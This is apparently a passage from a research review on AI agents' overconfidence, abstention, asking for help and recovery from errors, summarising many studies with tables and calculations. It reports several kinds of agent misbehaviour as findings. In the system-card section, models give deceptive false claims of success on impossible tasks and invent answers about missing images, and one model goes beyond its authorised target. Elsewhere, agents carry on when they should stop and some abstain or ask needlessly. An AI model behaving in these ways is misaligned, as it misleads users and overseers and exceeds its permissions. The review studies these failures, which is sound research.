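| Accuracy on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition | 57% | 50% |

The mixture worked less well for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which still declined only 4% of the unanswerable word problems. It declined most of them only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the mixture.

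The 99% figure may overstate what the larger model learned. All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so they don't measure whether the model also began to decline factual questions it could answer.

The new reward also doesn't teach a model to recognise the limits of its skill, only to spot faulty problems. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability *u*, and the model would solve it with probability *a* if it is answerable. Declining earns an average reward of *u*, and attempting an answer earns (1 − *u*) × *a*. If *a* is 50%, declining is better only when *u* is above one-third. If the problem is certainly answerable, declining earns nothing, so the model has no reason to decline a hard problem, even if it has only a 1% chance of solving it.

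### Tracing abstention to individual examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether particular fine-tuning examples control how often a model abstains. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's behavior would change if one example counted slightly more in training. For four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, they identified the examples predicted to increase abstention most and those predicted to reduce it most. One of the examples predicted to increase abstention asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explains that she is fictional.

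They then deleted the selected 2.5% of training examples or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the examples in the same order. The effects were small and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Varying the weight further didn't produce a clear pattern either.

Rewriting the responses had much larger effects. Models abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when they gave definite answers. These changes were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples, and were largest on the kinds of question the researchers had used to select the examples.

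The finding that deleting examples had little effect may not apply to success filters, which often remove far more than 2.5% of the data and remove failures systematically. The study also used ordinary instructions and responses instead of agent trajectories. The study does show that the response attached to an example can matter more than whether the example is present. A failed attempt that ends with a false claim of success might therefore teach an agent something very different from the same attempt ending with an admission of failure.

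### Preference training and the model's own text

Most chat models go through *instruction tuning*, which trains a base model to follow requests and often includes training on human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. They also showed the models each of the four answers separately and asked for a percentage confidence in it. The table averages calibration error across the six models.

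| Model version | Error in answer probabilities | Error in stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The errors in stated percentages are high partly because three of every four answers were wrong, and a model could give high confidence to all of them. Nearly two-thirds of that error was already present in the base models. Some of it may not be overconfidence, because base models may also be poor at following a request for a percentage.

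The best measure of a model's confidence can depend on the model and the test. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling their answers.

Preference training could cause overconfidence by rewarding a confident tone. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others, who found that the models used to score answers during this training often favour confident answers, whether or not those answers are correct. But preference training doesn't always have this effect. In Tülu 3, the DPO stage improved abstention on most kinds of question. The effect probably depends on which answers the preference data favour.

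Models are also more confident in answers presented as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put identical answers in either the model's message or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's message, depending on how the researchers measured it. Success-only training could strengthen this bias, because the model's own messages in the training data would nearly all lead to success. The researchers didn't vary the training data to test this.

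This bias can't explain all of agents' overconfidence. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that reviewed finished patches they had not written were still badly overconfident.

### Instruction tuning can also cause needless abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that instruction tuning can make models abstain more, which would not be expected if it simply made them more confident. They gave three models true-or-false logic problems that all had a definite answer, then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Using a random word such as "Cerulean" as the third option had a similar effect. An extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

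When the researchers removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models answered about 66% correctly. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But guessing would give 50%. If the models answered some questions reliably and guessed on the rest, a score of 66% means that they answered about 32% reliably, since 0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty.

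The researchers traced the effect to instruction tuning and found it weaker in larger models. A model can therefore be overconfident on one kind of question and abstain needlessly on another. Training that makes an agent say "I don't know" more often could improve its abstention score without improving its judgement.

### How much each cause can explain

These studies used different models and measures, so we can't tell precisely how much each cause contributes to the overconfidence. The causes also overlap, since success-only training can be part of instruction tuning and, like reinforcement learning, it counts declining a solvable task as failure.

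In the models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, instruction tuning as a whole and the chat format together account for most of the error in answer probabilities, but only about a third of the error in stated percentages. Presenting an answer as the model's own can add another 16 to 27 points of confidence, though this may partly result from the same training.

The strongest evidence on the loss of refusals points to rewards that give no credit for declining. Such rewards reduced one model's refusals by almost three-quarters, and adding problems where declining earned a reward largely reversed the loss. A confident tone in preference data is another plausible cause, but its effect varies too much to estimate its share.

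Training on successes had little effect on calibration in five of the six models that Yeom and colleagues tested, and a large effect in the sixth. It therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of overconfidence in models that answer questions. Its effect on agents could be larger, because their trajectories include decisions to stop, check and report success, but measuring this would require a clean test on agents.

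## Do agents stop or ask for help when they should?

Current agents often carry on with tasks they should abandon. Some ask for help too rarely and others too often. The right choice depends on the agent's chance of success, how bad failure would be and how burdensome it would be to get help.

### When help is worth its cost

Suppose success is worth *B*, failure costs *L*, and the agent's chance of succeeding alone is *p*. Going on alone is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If help costs *c* and the task then succeeds with probability *q*, asking is worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*. Going on alone is at least as good as asking only if:

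*p ≥ q − c/(B + L)*

An agent should therefore ask more readily when help is reliable or easy to get, or when the stakes are higher. If *B* and *L* are both 1, *q* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.70 and the expected value of asking is 0.40.

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% of them worked. An agent with those beliefs would continue without asking for help, expecting to gain 0.46 per task, but would lose 0.30. Asking would have been better by 0.70. The agent follows the rule correctly but uses a wrong estimate of its chance of success, as the models in the contract experiment did.

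Suppose the agent learned its true success rate but still couldn't tell which tasks it would fail. It would ask for help every time and earn 0.40 per task. If it could also identify the 35% of tasks it can do alone, it would earn 1 on each of those and 0.40 on the rest, averaging 0.61. In this example, correcting the agent's average confidence adds 0.70 per task, and knowing exactly which tasks it will fail adds another 0.21.

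The agent can also stop, which is worth 0 here. Stopping is best when the agent's chance of succeeding on its own is below 50% and the penalty for asking for help is more than 0.90.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can tell when not to act. It gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

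Gemini 3.1 Pro got the most pairs right (59.5%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (59.4%), and the average was 45.7%. All the models are older than today's best, but those that were better at tasks did not seem to be better at judging when to stop. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. If the two abilities were unrelated, models would get about 48% of pairs right (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average.

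Many agents that failed to stop had the information they needed to do so. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of failures to stop happened after a tool had returned evidence of the problem.

Under the decision rule, agents should be more cautious when failure would do more harm, but the models showed little sign of this. They correctly declined 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something in the environment and 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. Seven models also noticed a problem too late, cancelling a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

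In another 17.8% of the cases where agents should have declined, they took no harmful action but did not clearly refuse or ask a question. This is safer than acting, but the user may not realise the task is unfinished.

### Impossible tasks

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran three strong models on solvable tasks, then made the tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful attempt had used. They instructed nine models to judge whether each task was possible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. The models still failed to stop on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the impossible tasks. Failed attempts used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping.

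These figures are hard to interpret. The study also counts the impossible tasks each model completed correctly, and for every model and dataset this count equals the number of tasks on which the model failed to stop. If both counts were right, every attempt at an impossible task would have succeeded. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 of these supposed successes by hand and found that in 91 the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suggest that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks. Many of the recorded failures to stop may therefore be quick answers rather than long, hopeless attempts.

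Qwen3.5-122B failed to stop on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% or 4.1%, depending on the other model, when it wrote the plan and another model carried it out. Listing the necessary tools before starting may make it easier to notice that one is missing. But this measure covers only impossible tasks, so a planner that also rejected many possible tasks would score just as well.

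### Can a prompt bring quitting back?

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions could make agents quit risky tasks. It used ToolEmu, a set of 144 scenarios in which the user's request leaves out something important and a language model simulates the tools. Each of 12 models worked under three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit in four situations, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely.

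Another language model rated each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The table shows changes from the standard prompt.

| Model | Quit rate, permitted | Quit rate, required | Safety, permitted | Safety, required | Helpfulness, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | +0.45 | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | +0.38 | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | −0.03 | +0.33 | −0.06 |
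| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 2% | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| **Average of all 12** | 10% | 25% | +0.17 | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Permission alone did little for most models. Requiring them to quit worked better, although the Llama models hardly responded.

The models that did respond could still quit, so training had not removed that ability, even if it had made quitting rare by default. This is consistent with the theory that training only on successes makes agents quit less. Filtering out failed trajectories removes examples of quitting from the situations in the training data, but a prompt that makes quitting a duty creates a different situation, which the data may never have covered. The experiment can't show that filtering made quitting rare, because it didn't compare models trained in different ways.

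It also doesn't show that the models knew when they would fail. The prompt listed the conditions for quitting, which concerned risk and missing information, not the model's skill. All the scenarios were risky, so a model could become safer by quitting more often, even if it didn't choose well when to quit. The average loss of helpfulness was small, but it may be larger in ordinary work, where quitting is more often a mistake.

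The instruction probably also made GPT-5 act more carefully on the tasks it didn't quit. GPT-5 quit only 12% of tasks, so for quitting alone to explain its overall safety gain of 0.33, scores on those tasks would have had to rise by about 2.8 points on average, out of a possible 3.

### Models have different thresholds for asking

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) studies when models pass a decision to a person. It uses a simpler rule, which assumes that the person is always right and that success earns nothing extra. Under this rule, the agent should act alone if its chance of being right is at least 1 − (penalty for asking ÷ penalty for an error). If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for asking, the threshold is 75%.

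A proof shows that a constant bias in an agent's confidence shifts its threshold for going on alone by the same amount, and that a larger bias in either direction does more harm. If an agent is 38 percentage points too confident and aims to go on alone only when its chance of success is above 70%, it will in fact do so whenever its true chance is above 32%.

The researchers tested eight models on decisions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. The prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. The researchers varied that accuracy to estimate each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it would pass half of its decisions to a person.

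The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means a model would pass on more than half of its decisions even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold; GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, was at 91%.

To estimate the models' confidence in their own predictions, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and measured how often each model still asked for help. By this indirect measure, models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but its estimates for particular conditions ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

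Correcting an agent's confidence may not be enough to correct its decisions. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its accuracy at 97% but still asked for help too readily. In the contract experiment, however, the models' decisions closely followed their stated estimates. One difference is that the contracts stated what success and failure were worth, while the standard prompts in the Mixtral study did not mention costs.

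The effect of telling models that an error is four times as bad as asking for help depended on the model and on how much it reasoned. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time without being told this ratio and 64% of the time when told. Letting it reason at length left it at 62% without the ratio but raised it to 79% with the ratio. Giving GPT-5-mini both the ratio and lengthy reasoning raised it from 65% to 87%.

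Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the model's accuracy from the prompt, calculated the expected cost of an error and compared it with the cost of asking. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it hadn't been trained on. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, its score fell to about 84% and it made up accuracy figures. The training had taught it to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy.

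### Handing over a task partway through

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies a similar rule while an agent is still working. A small model keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success and can pass the task to a larger model. At the last step, it should hand over if its estimate is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the larger model's success rate, *γ* is the penalty for handing over and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. This is the rule for asking with *B* set to zero.

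Earlier in the task, handing over saves the small model's remaining steps, but waiting may reveal whether it will succeed. In Shaikh's simulation, the penalty for each further step was small, so the best policy was to wait unless the small model's estimated chance of success fell below a threshold. That threshold rose from 2% to 8% during the work, then jumped to 75% at the end. A simpler policy that ignored the value of waiting handed over 62% of tasks at the first step.

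Shaikh proves that, under certain conditions, errors in the estimate add at most *L* times their average size to the cost. When success also has a value, as in the first example, the multiplier is *B* + *L*. An error of 38 points could then add up to 0.76 per task, close to the 0.70 that the overconfident agent lost.

Confident mistakes do the most damage because they keep the agent from asking for help when it most needs it. When Shaikh altered the simulation so that 30% of the small model's failures looked like successes, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help than before.

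Shaikh also tried the method on 257 short Python tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The estimate came from the probabilities the small model assigned to its tokens. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. It solved 74.7% of tasks, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone, and generated about the same number of tokens. The larger model uses more compute per token, though, so the system probably used more compute overall.

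The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those the small model had failed. The *q* in the rule should therefore be the helper's chance of success on the particular task, which can be low when the task is hard. With *B* and *L* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, asking a helper with a 55.7% chance of success is worth −0.39, which is worse than going on alone with a 35% chance. Stopping is better than either.

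### Asking about vague requests

An agent may also need to ask what the user wants. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks, one for online shopping and one for household chores in a text-based simulation. For example, a shopping request might no longer specify the colour of a shirt. If the agent asked about a vague task, it received the full request and could continue.

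At each step, the agent rated its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the request was. It had to ask for help if the incompleteness rating reached 0.5. The table shows how well five models chose when to ask.

| Model | Shopping: questions that were needed | Shopping: vague tasks where it asked | Household: questions that were needed | Household: vague tasks where it asked |
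|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 11% | 94% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 70% | 59% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69% | 83% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50% | 51% | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24% | 26% | 71% | 73% |

On household tasks, GPT-5.1 rarely asked unnecessary questions but missed half of the vague requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught nearly all of them but asked many questions it didn't need to. GPT-5.1 also overestimated its chance of success on every benchmark.

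Separating the two kinds of uncertainty worked better than using a single confidence rating, but on average the models still made the right choice about asking in only 68% of household tasks and 49% of shopping tasks. Since half the tasks were vague, always asking would have been right about 50% of the time. The shopping tasks may be harder because a request for a shirt can look complete without a colour, whereas a request to put "something" in a container is obviously missing a detail.

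Imitating a better-informed person could lead an agent to miss such gaps, but Matsnev compared finished models, so the experiment can't show whether it did.

### Counting a correct stop as success

Xue and colleagues count a declaration of failure as success on EvoCUA's impossible tasks, so some examples of quitting pass their filter. They remove every action before the declaration from these examples.

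Training on the edited examples teaches the agent that it is allowed to give up, and perhaps how to recognise an impossible request early. It probably doesn't teach the agent to stop after trying and failing, because the examples contain no failed attempts, only a request and a starting screen followed by a decision to stop.

When the starting screen doesn't reveal that a task is impossible, it matters whether the training examples of giving up include the searches that came first. Suppose 100 tasks ask an agent to edit a file, and in 10 of them the file doesn't exist. All 100 look the same until the agent searches. If the developer removes the searches from the 10 impossible examples, an agent that imitates the examples perfectly will give up immediately on 10% of tasks. On average, it will wrongly abandon 9 of the 90 possible tasks and start work on 9 of the 10 impossible ones. If the searches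 stay in, the agent can learn to look for the file first and stop only when it is missing.

Editing a trajectory can also remove the evidence for a decision. If the agent's later reasoning mentions something it found during the deleted steps, the model learns to state findings it hasn't checked. A similar problem arises when a model imitates an expert who knew more than it does.

Some editing is justified because an unedited attempt might contain 30 pointless clicks before the agent gives up, and a model trained on it could learn to waste effort in the same way. A developer could remove those clicks but keep the steps that revealed the problem.

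A later stage of EvoCUA's training uses pairs of responses to the screen that follows an error. In the preferred response, the agent pauses, notes that the screen is not what it expected and plans a repair, while in the other it carries on regardless. This teaches the agent to stop and think after an error, but then to continue the task rather than abandon it or ask for help.

### OpenAI's training on impossible tasks

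OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns that models may learn to be overconfident, or to trick imperfect graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

The training covered three kinds of problem. Some coding tasks had an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as a lack of network access. In other tasks, tools such as the web browser returned errors or did not work. In the rest, the request lacked something essential, such as the image it asked about. Some of the coding tasks were also too large for the model. Training on these comes closer to teaching a model the limits of its own ability than the reward used by Shi and colleagues, which encouraged models to decline only unanswerable problems.

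The card compares the new model with o3, its predecessor.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench questions correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

On the first three tests, which closely resemble the training, the rate of deceptive responses fell by 64% to 90%. The share of unanswerable questions the model wrongly answered fell by only about 16% on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of them. The model may therefore have learned to handle particular kinds of obstacle better than it learned to recognise impossible tasks in general. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

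The improvement did not carry over to every situation in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2's reasoning model was initially more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. This was partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, and the model followed it when it should have said that the image was missing. The model also tried to write the whole program from scratch on some coding tasks where the request did not match the existing program. OpenAI considers this arguably benign, because the model made a real attempt and did not falsely claim success. But asking the user whether this was the right program would have taken less work.

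Deception rates in ordinary use have been low. OpenAI's monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI later reported 1.6% for GPT-5.2. These figures cover several kinds of deception, including invented citations, and most everyday requests are possible to fulfill. Deception can still be common on demanding tasks, as Smyth and colleagues found with the GPT-5.6 models and long file reviews.

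More recently, OpenAI tested whether models facing difficult or impossible tasks would exceed their permissions. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when run without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did. An agent that stays within its permissions could still waste hours on an impossible task or report false success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

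### The cost of stopping and asking too often

Agents also do worse when they ask for help unnecessarily. With the payoffs from the first example, an agent with a 95% chance of success earns an average of 0.90 by going on alone and 0.40 by asking. In the study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, models were right in roughly 78% of cases. If asking carries a penalty of 1 and an error carries a penalty of 4, a model with that accuracy that never asks has an average penalty of 0.88 per decision. A model that always asks has a penalty of 1 per decision, so it does worse than one that never asks.

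How much caution is worthwhile depends on how often tasks contain a problem and how much harm a wrong action does. The two best models that Liu and colleagues tested had almost the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro handled more of the tasks it should do (90.5% versus 76.5%), and Claude Opus 4.7 handled more of those it should decline (79.0% versus 65.4%). If an agent should decline one task in ten, Opus is the better choice only if a wrong action does more than about nine times as much harm as leaving a good task undone.

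Thinking about whether to ask can also take effort away from the task. Matsnev found that agents' average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% when they had to rate how incomplete each request was. The loss was larger on some demanding tasks, such as a set of simulated websites where the success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. In some of the extra failures, the agents reasoned at length about whether the request was complete but little about what to do next.

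Developers are trying to reduce needless questions too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes unnecessary requests for confirmation among the deceptive behaviours it tracks. When GPT-5.4 operates a computer, it follows a confirmation policy with separate rules for high-risk actions. Developers can adjust this policy to require more confirmations where mistakes would be serious and fewer where interruptions are the bigger problem.

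Asking less often can make a model better in some conversations and worse in others. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less background information than GPT-5.2 in health conversations. GPT-5.4 responded more precisely when the user had already given enough information, but was worse at asking for details that might be missing.

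## Can agents recover from mistakes that their training data never showed?

Agents can recover from some mistakes that their training data never covered, but current agents leave many errors unrepaired. To recover, an agent has to notice the error and then repair it. If it notices 40% of its errors and repairs half of those, it recovers from 20% of its errors. That rate would rise to 30% if the agent repaired 75% of the errors it noticed, or if it noticed 60% and still repaired half, so the recovery rate alone doesn't show which ability improved. This matters because an agent that notices an error it can't repair can still stop or ask for help.

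### How one mistake leads to others

An imitator learns from the situations its expert reached. If it makes a mistake the expert never made, it may reach a situation that none of its examples cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose an imitator's chance of making a mistake at each step, ε, is 1% while it stays in familiar situations. In the worst case, every step after its first mistake is also wrong, so the chance that step *t* is wrong is 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*. Summing this over a task of *T* steps gives the expected number of wrong steps, which is roughly ε*T*²/2 when mistakes are rare. The table compares this case with two agents that can recover.

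| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the agent never recovers | If it has a 20% chance of recovering at each step | If it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 7.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

When the task doubles from 20 to 40 steps, the agent that never recovers takes nearly four times as many wrong steps. For the agent with a 20% chance of recovering at each step, a mistake lasts five steps on average, and the number of wrong steps grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. Even a modest ability to recover therefore prevents most of the wrong steps on long tasks.

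Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that an imitator's expected loss can exceed its expert's by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length, *T*. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, reduces this problem by also training the imitator on the expert's answers in situations the imitator reaches. After several rounds, the imitator's extra loss is at most about *u*ε*T*, where ε is its error rate in those situations and *u* is the most that one wrong step can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards.

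If the expert can quickly repair any mistake, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length, *T*. If a mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically.

These are worst-case limits. A language model's pretraining text describes many mistakes and corrections, so the model may handle situations that its fine-tuning examples don't cover.

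### What a success filter does to examples of recovery

Expert iteration trains an agent on its own successful attempts, so the data include situations the agent itself reaches. Unlike DAgger, it has no expert to supply the right action. The data therefore include examples of recovery from a kind of error only if the agent sometimes recovers from it, and even then those examples become rarer.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and recorded which attempts included a failed action, such as a malformed command or one that the environment rejected. Qwen3-8B made such an error in 27.0% of its attempts. It succeeded in 8.2% of the attempts with an error and 40.1% of those without one. Keeping only its successes would therefore cut the share of attempts with an error from 27% to about 7%.

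For Claude Sonnet 4, the share would fall only from 77% to about 55%, because the model succeeded in 28% of its attempts that included an error. A filter therefore removes fewer examples of recovery when the agent that supplies the data is good at recovering.

The filter's formula implies that a model that perfectly copies the kept attempts will recover more often than before from any error it could already sometimes repair. A real model may not learn to do this well from so few examples of recovery. Some projects, including CUA-Master, also remove recoveries on purpose.

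### Learning from dead ends

In Countdown, a player combines numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained two small language models from scratch on the same 500,000 puzzles, each with four numbers. One model learned only from correct solutions. The other learned from written records of simple programs searching for solutions, including their dead ends and backtracking. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new puzzles, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on solutions.

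The model trained on searches did better even though 43% of its examples never reached the target. But it also had an advantage in the test, because it could try many paths in one long answer, and a puzzle counted as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in that answer.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of model more fairly by giving them the same amount of computation. The model trained on solutions made many separate attempts at each puzzle, and the puzzle was counted as solved if any attempt was right. This model did better than the one trained on searches on Countdown, but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles.

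The researchers found two reasons why learning from searches can hurt. First, the Countdown model had copied the search program's inefficient habits, and it tended to make more mistakes on the puzzles where the program had made more. Second, the model wrote out more than it needed to. When the researchers left one step out of the written searches, so that the model had to do that step without writing it down, it did about as well as the model trained on solutions.

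Compounding error may help explain why Sudoku was different. A Countdown solution takes three operations, while these Sudoku grids had about 60 empty cells. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 86% of three-step solutions without a mistake, but only about 5% of 60-step ones.

Repeated attempts work well only if the agent can start again and has a reliable way to check the results. A Countdown player has both, but an agent that has already emailed a customer can't undo the email by starting over, so it depends more on recovering within a single attempt.

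Success-only training can still work well when the successful trajectories include dead ends. Gandhi and colleagues trained their search model further on its own correct searches, and also tried another reinforcement-learning method. The resulting models solved 36% of previously unsolved puzzles. Qin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning consistently improved models that had learned to search, while for models trained on solutions, it improved first attempts but made repeated attempts less effective.

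### Errors that models miss in their own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If a model corrects the error only when it appears in the user's message, it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own reply.

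Tsui calls this gap the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as:

*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's text ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's text)*

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. At that average, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of errors in the user's text would reach it after only 28% of the same errors in its own. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, and models trained to reason at length had little or none.

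Training data probably explain much of the difference. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "No" in fine-tuning datasets. The median response contained none of these words in ordinary chat datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets written by reasoning models. The reasoning models' responses are also much longer, which accounts for some of the gap.

A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, but the model improved on mathematical tests, so it probably learned a general tendency to correct itself.

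Models could also correct themselves without extra training. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. But every answer in this test started out wrong, so rechecking could only help. In ordinary use, the same prompt might also lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

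Most of these results come from planted errors, which can be easier to spot than a model's own. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. A habit of checking would therefore help with some of a model's own errors, but perhaps not most.

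The experiment also doesn't test a success filter. Chat datasets contain few corrections mainly because people prefer polished answers, whereas a success filter keeps any error that the agent later repaired. Since about 5,000 examples were enough to restore much of the habit, the recoveries left after filtering might be enough to preserve it.

### How often agents recover

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B recovered from errors in its ordinary attempts at two benchmarks, in which agents use tools over several turns of conversation. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them. About 84% of attempts contained an error, and the agent corrected every error in only 14% of those attempts.

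*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 attempts at desktop and web tasks. Two models marked the errors independently and three researchers checked every mark. The table shows recovery rates from both studies.

| Agent's model | Tasks | Errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | tool use in conversation | 18.7% |
| GPT-5 | websites | 32.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | desktop software | 45.6% |
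| Kimi K2.5 | desktop software | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | desktop software | 65.9% |

Only the three desktop results are directly comparable. The two studies used different tasks, and Li and Cai counted each wrong step as an error, while Duan and colleagues counted a run of failed attempts at the same problem as one error. On the desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recovered most often, at 64.4%, compared with 52.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

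In one web attempt, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's page. It noticed the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later. When agents recovered, they usually noticed the error within about one step, as in this attempt, but repair times varied more. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, and the longest took 78.

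These times leave out errors that the agents never repaired, some of which they may never have noticed. The results therefore don't show that agents notice most errors quickly. An agent that misses an error at first may be unlikely to notice it later.

Repairing only some errors did little good. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. If an agent has a 66% chance of repairing each error, independently of the others, it has only a 29% chance of repairing three out of three.

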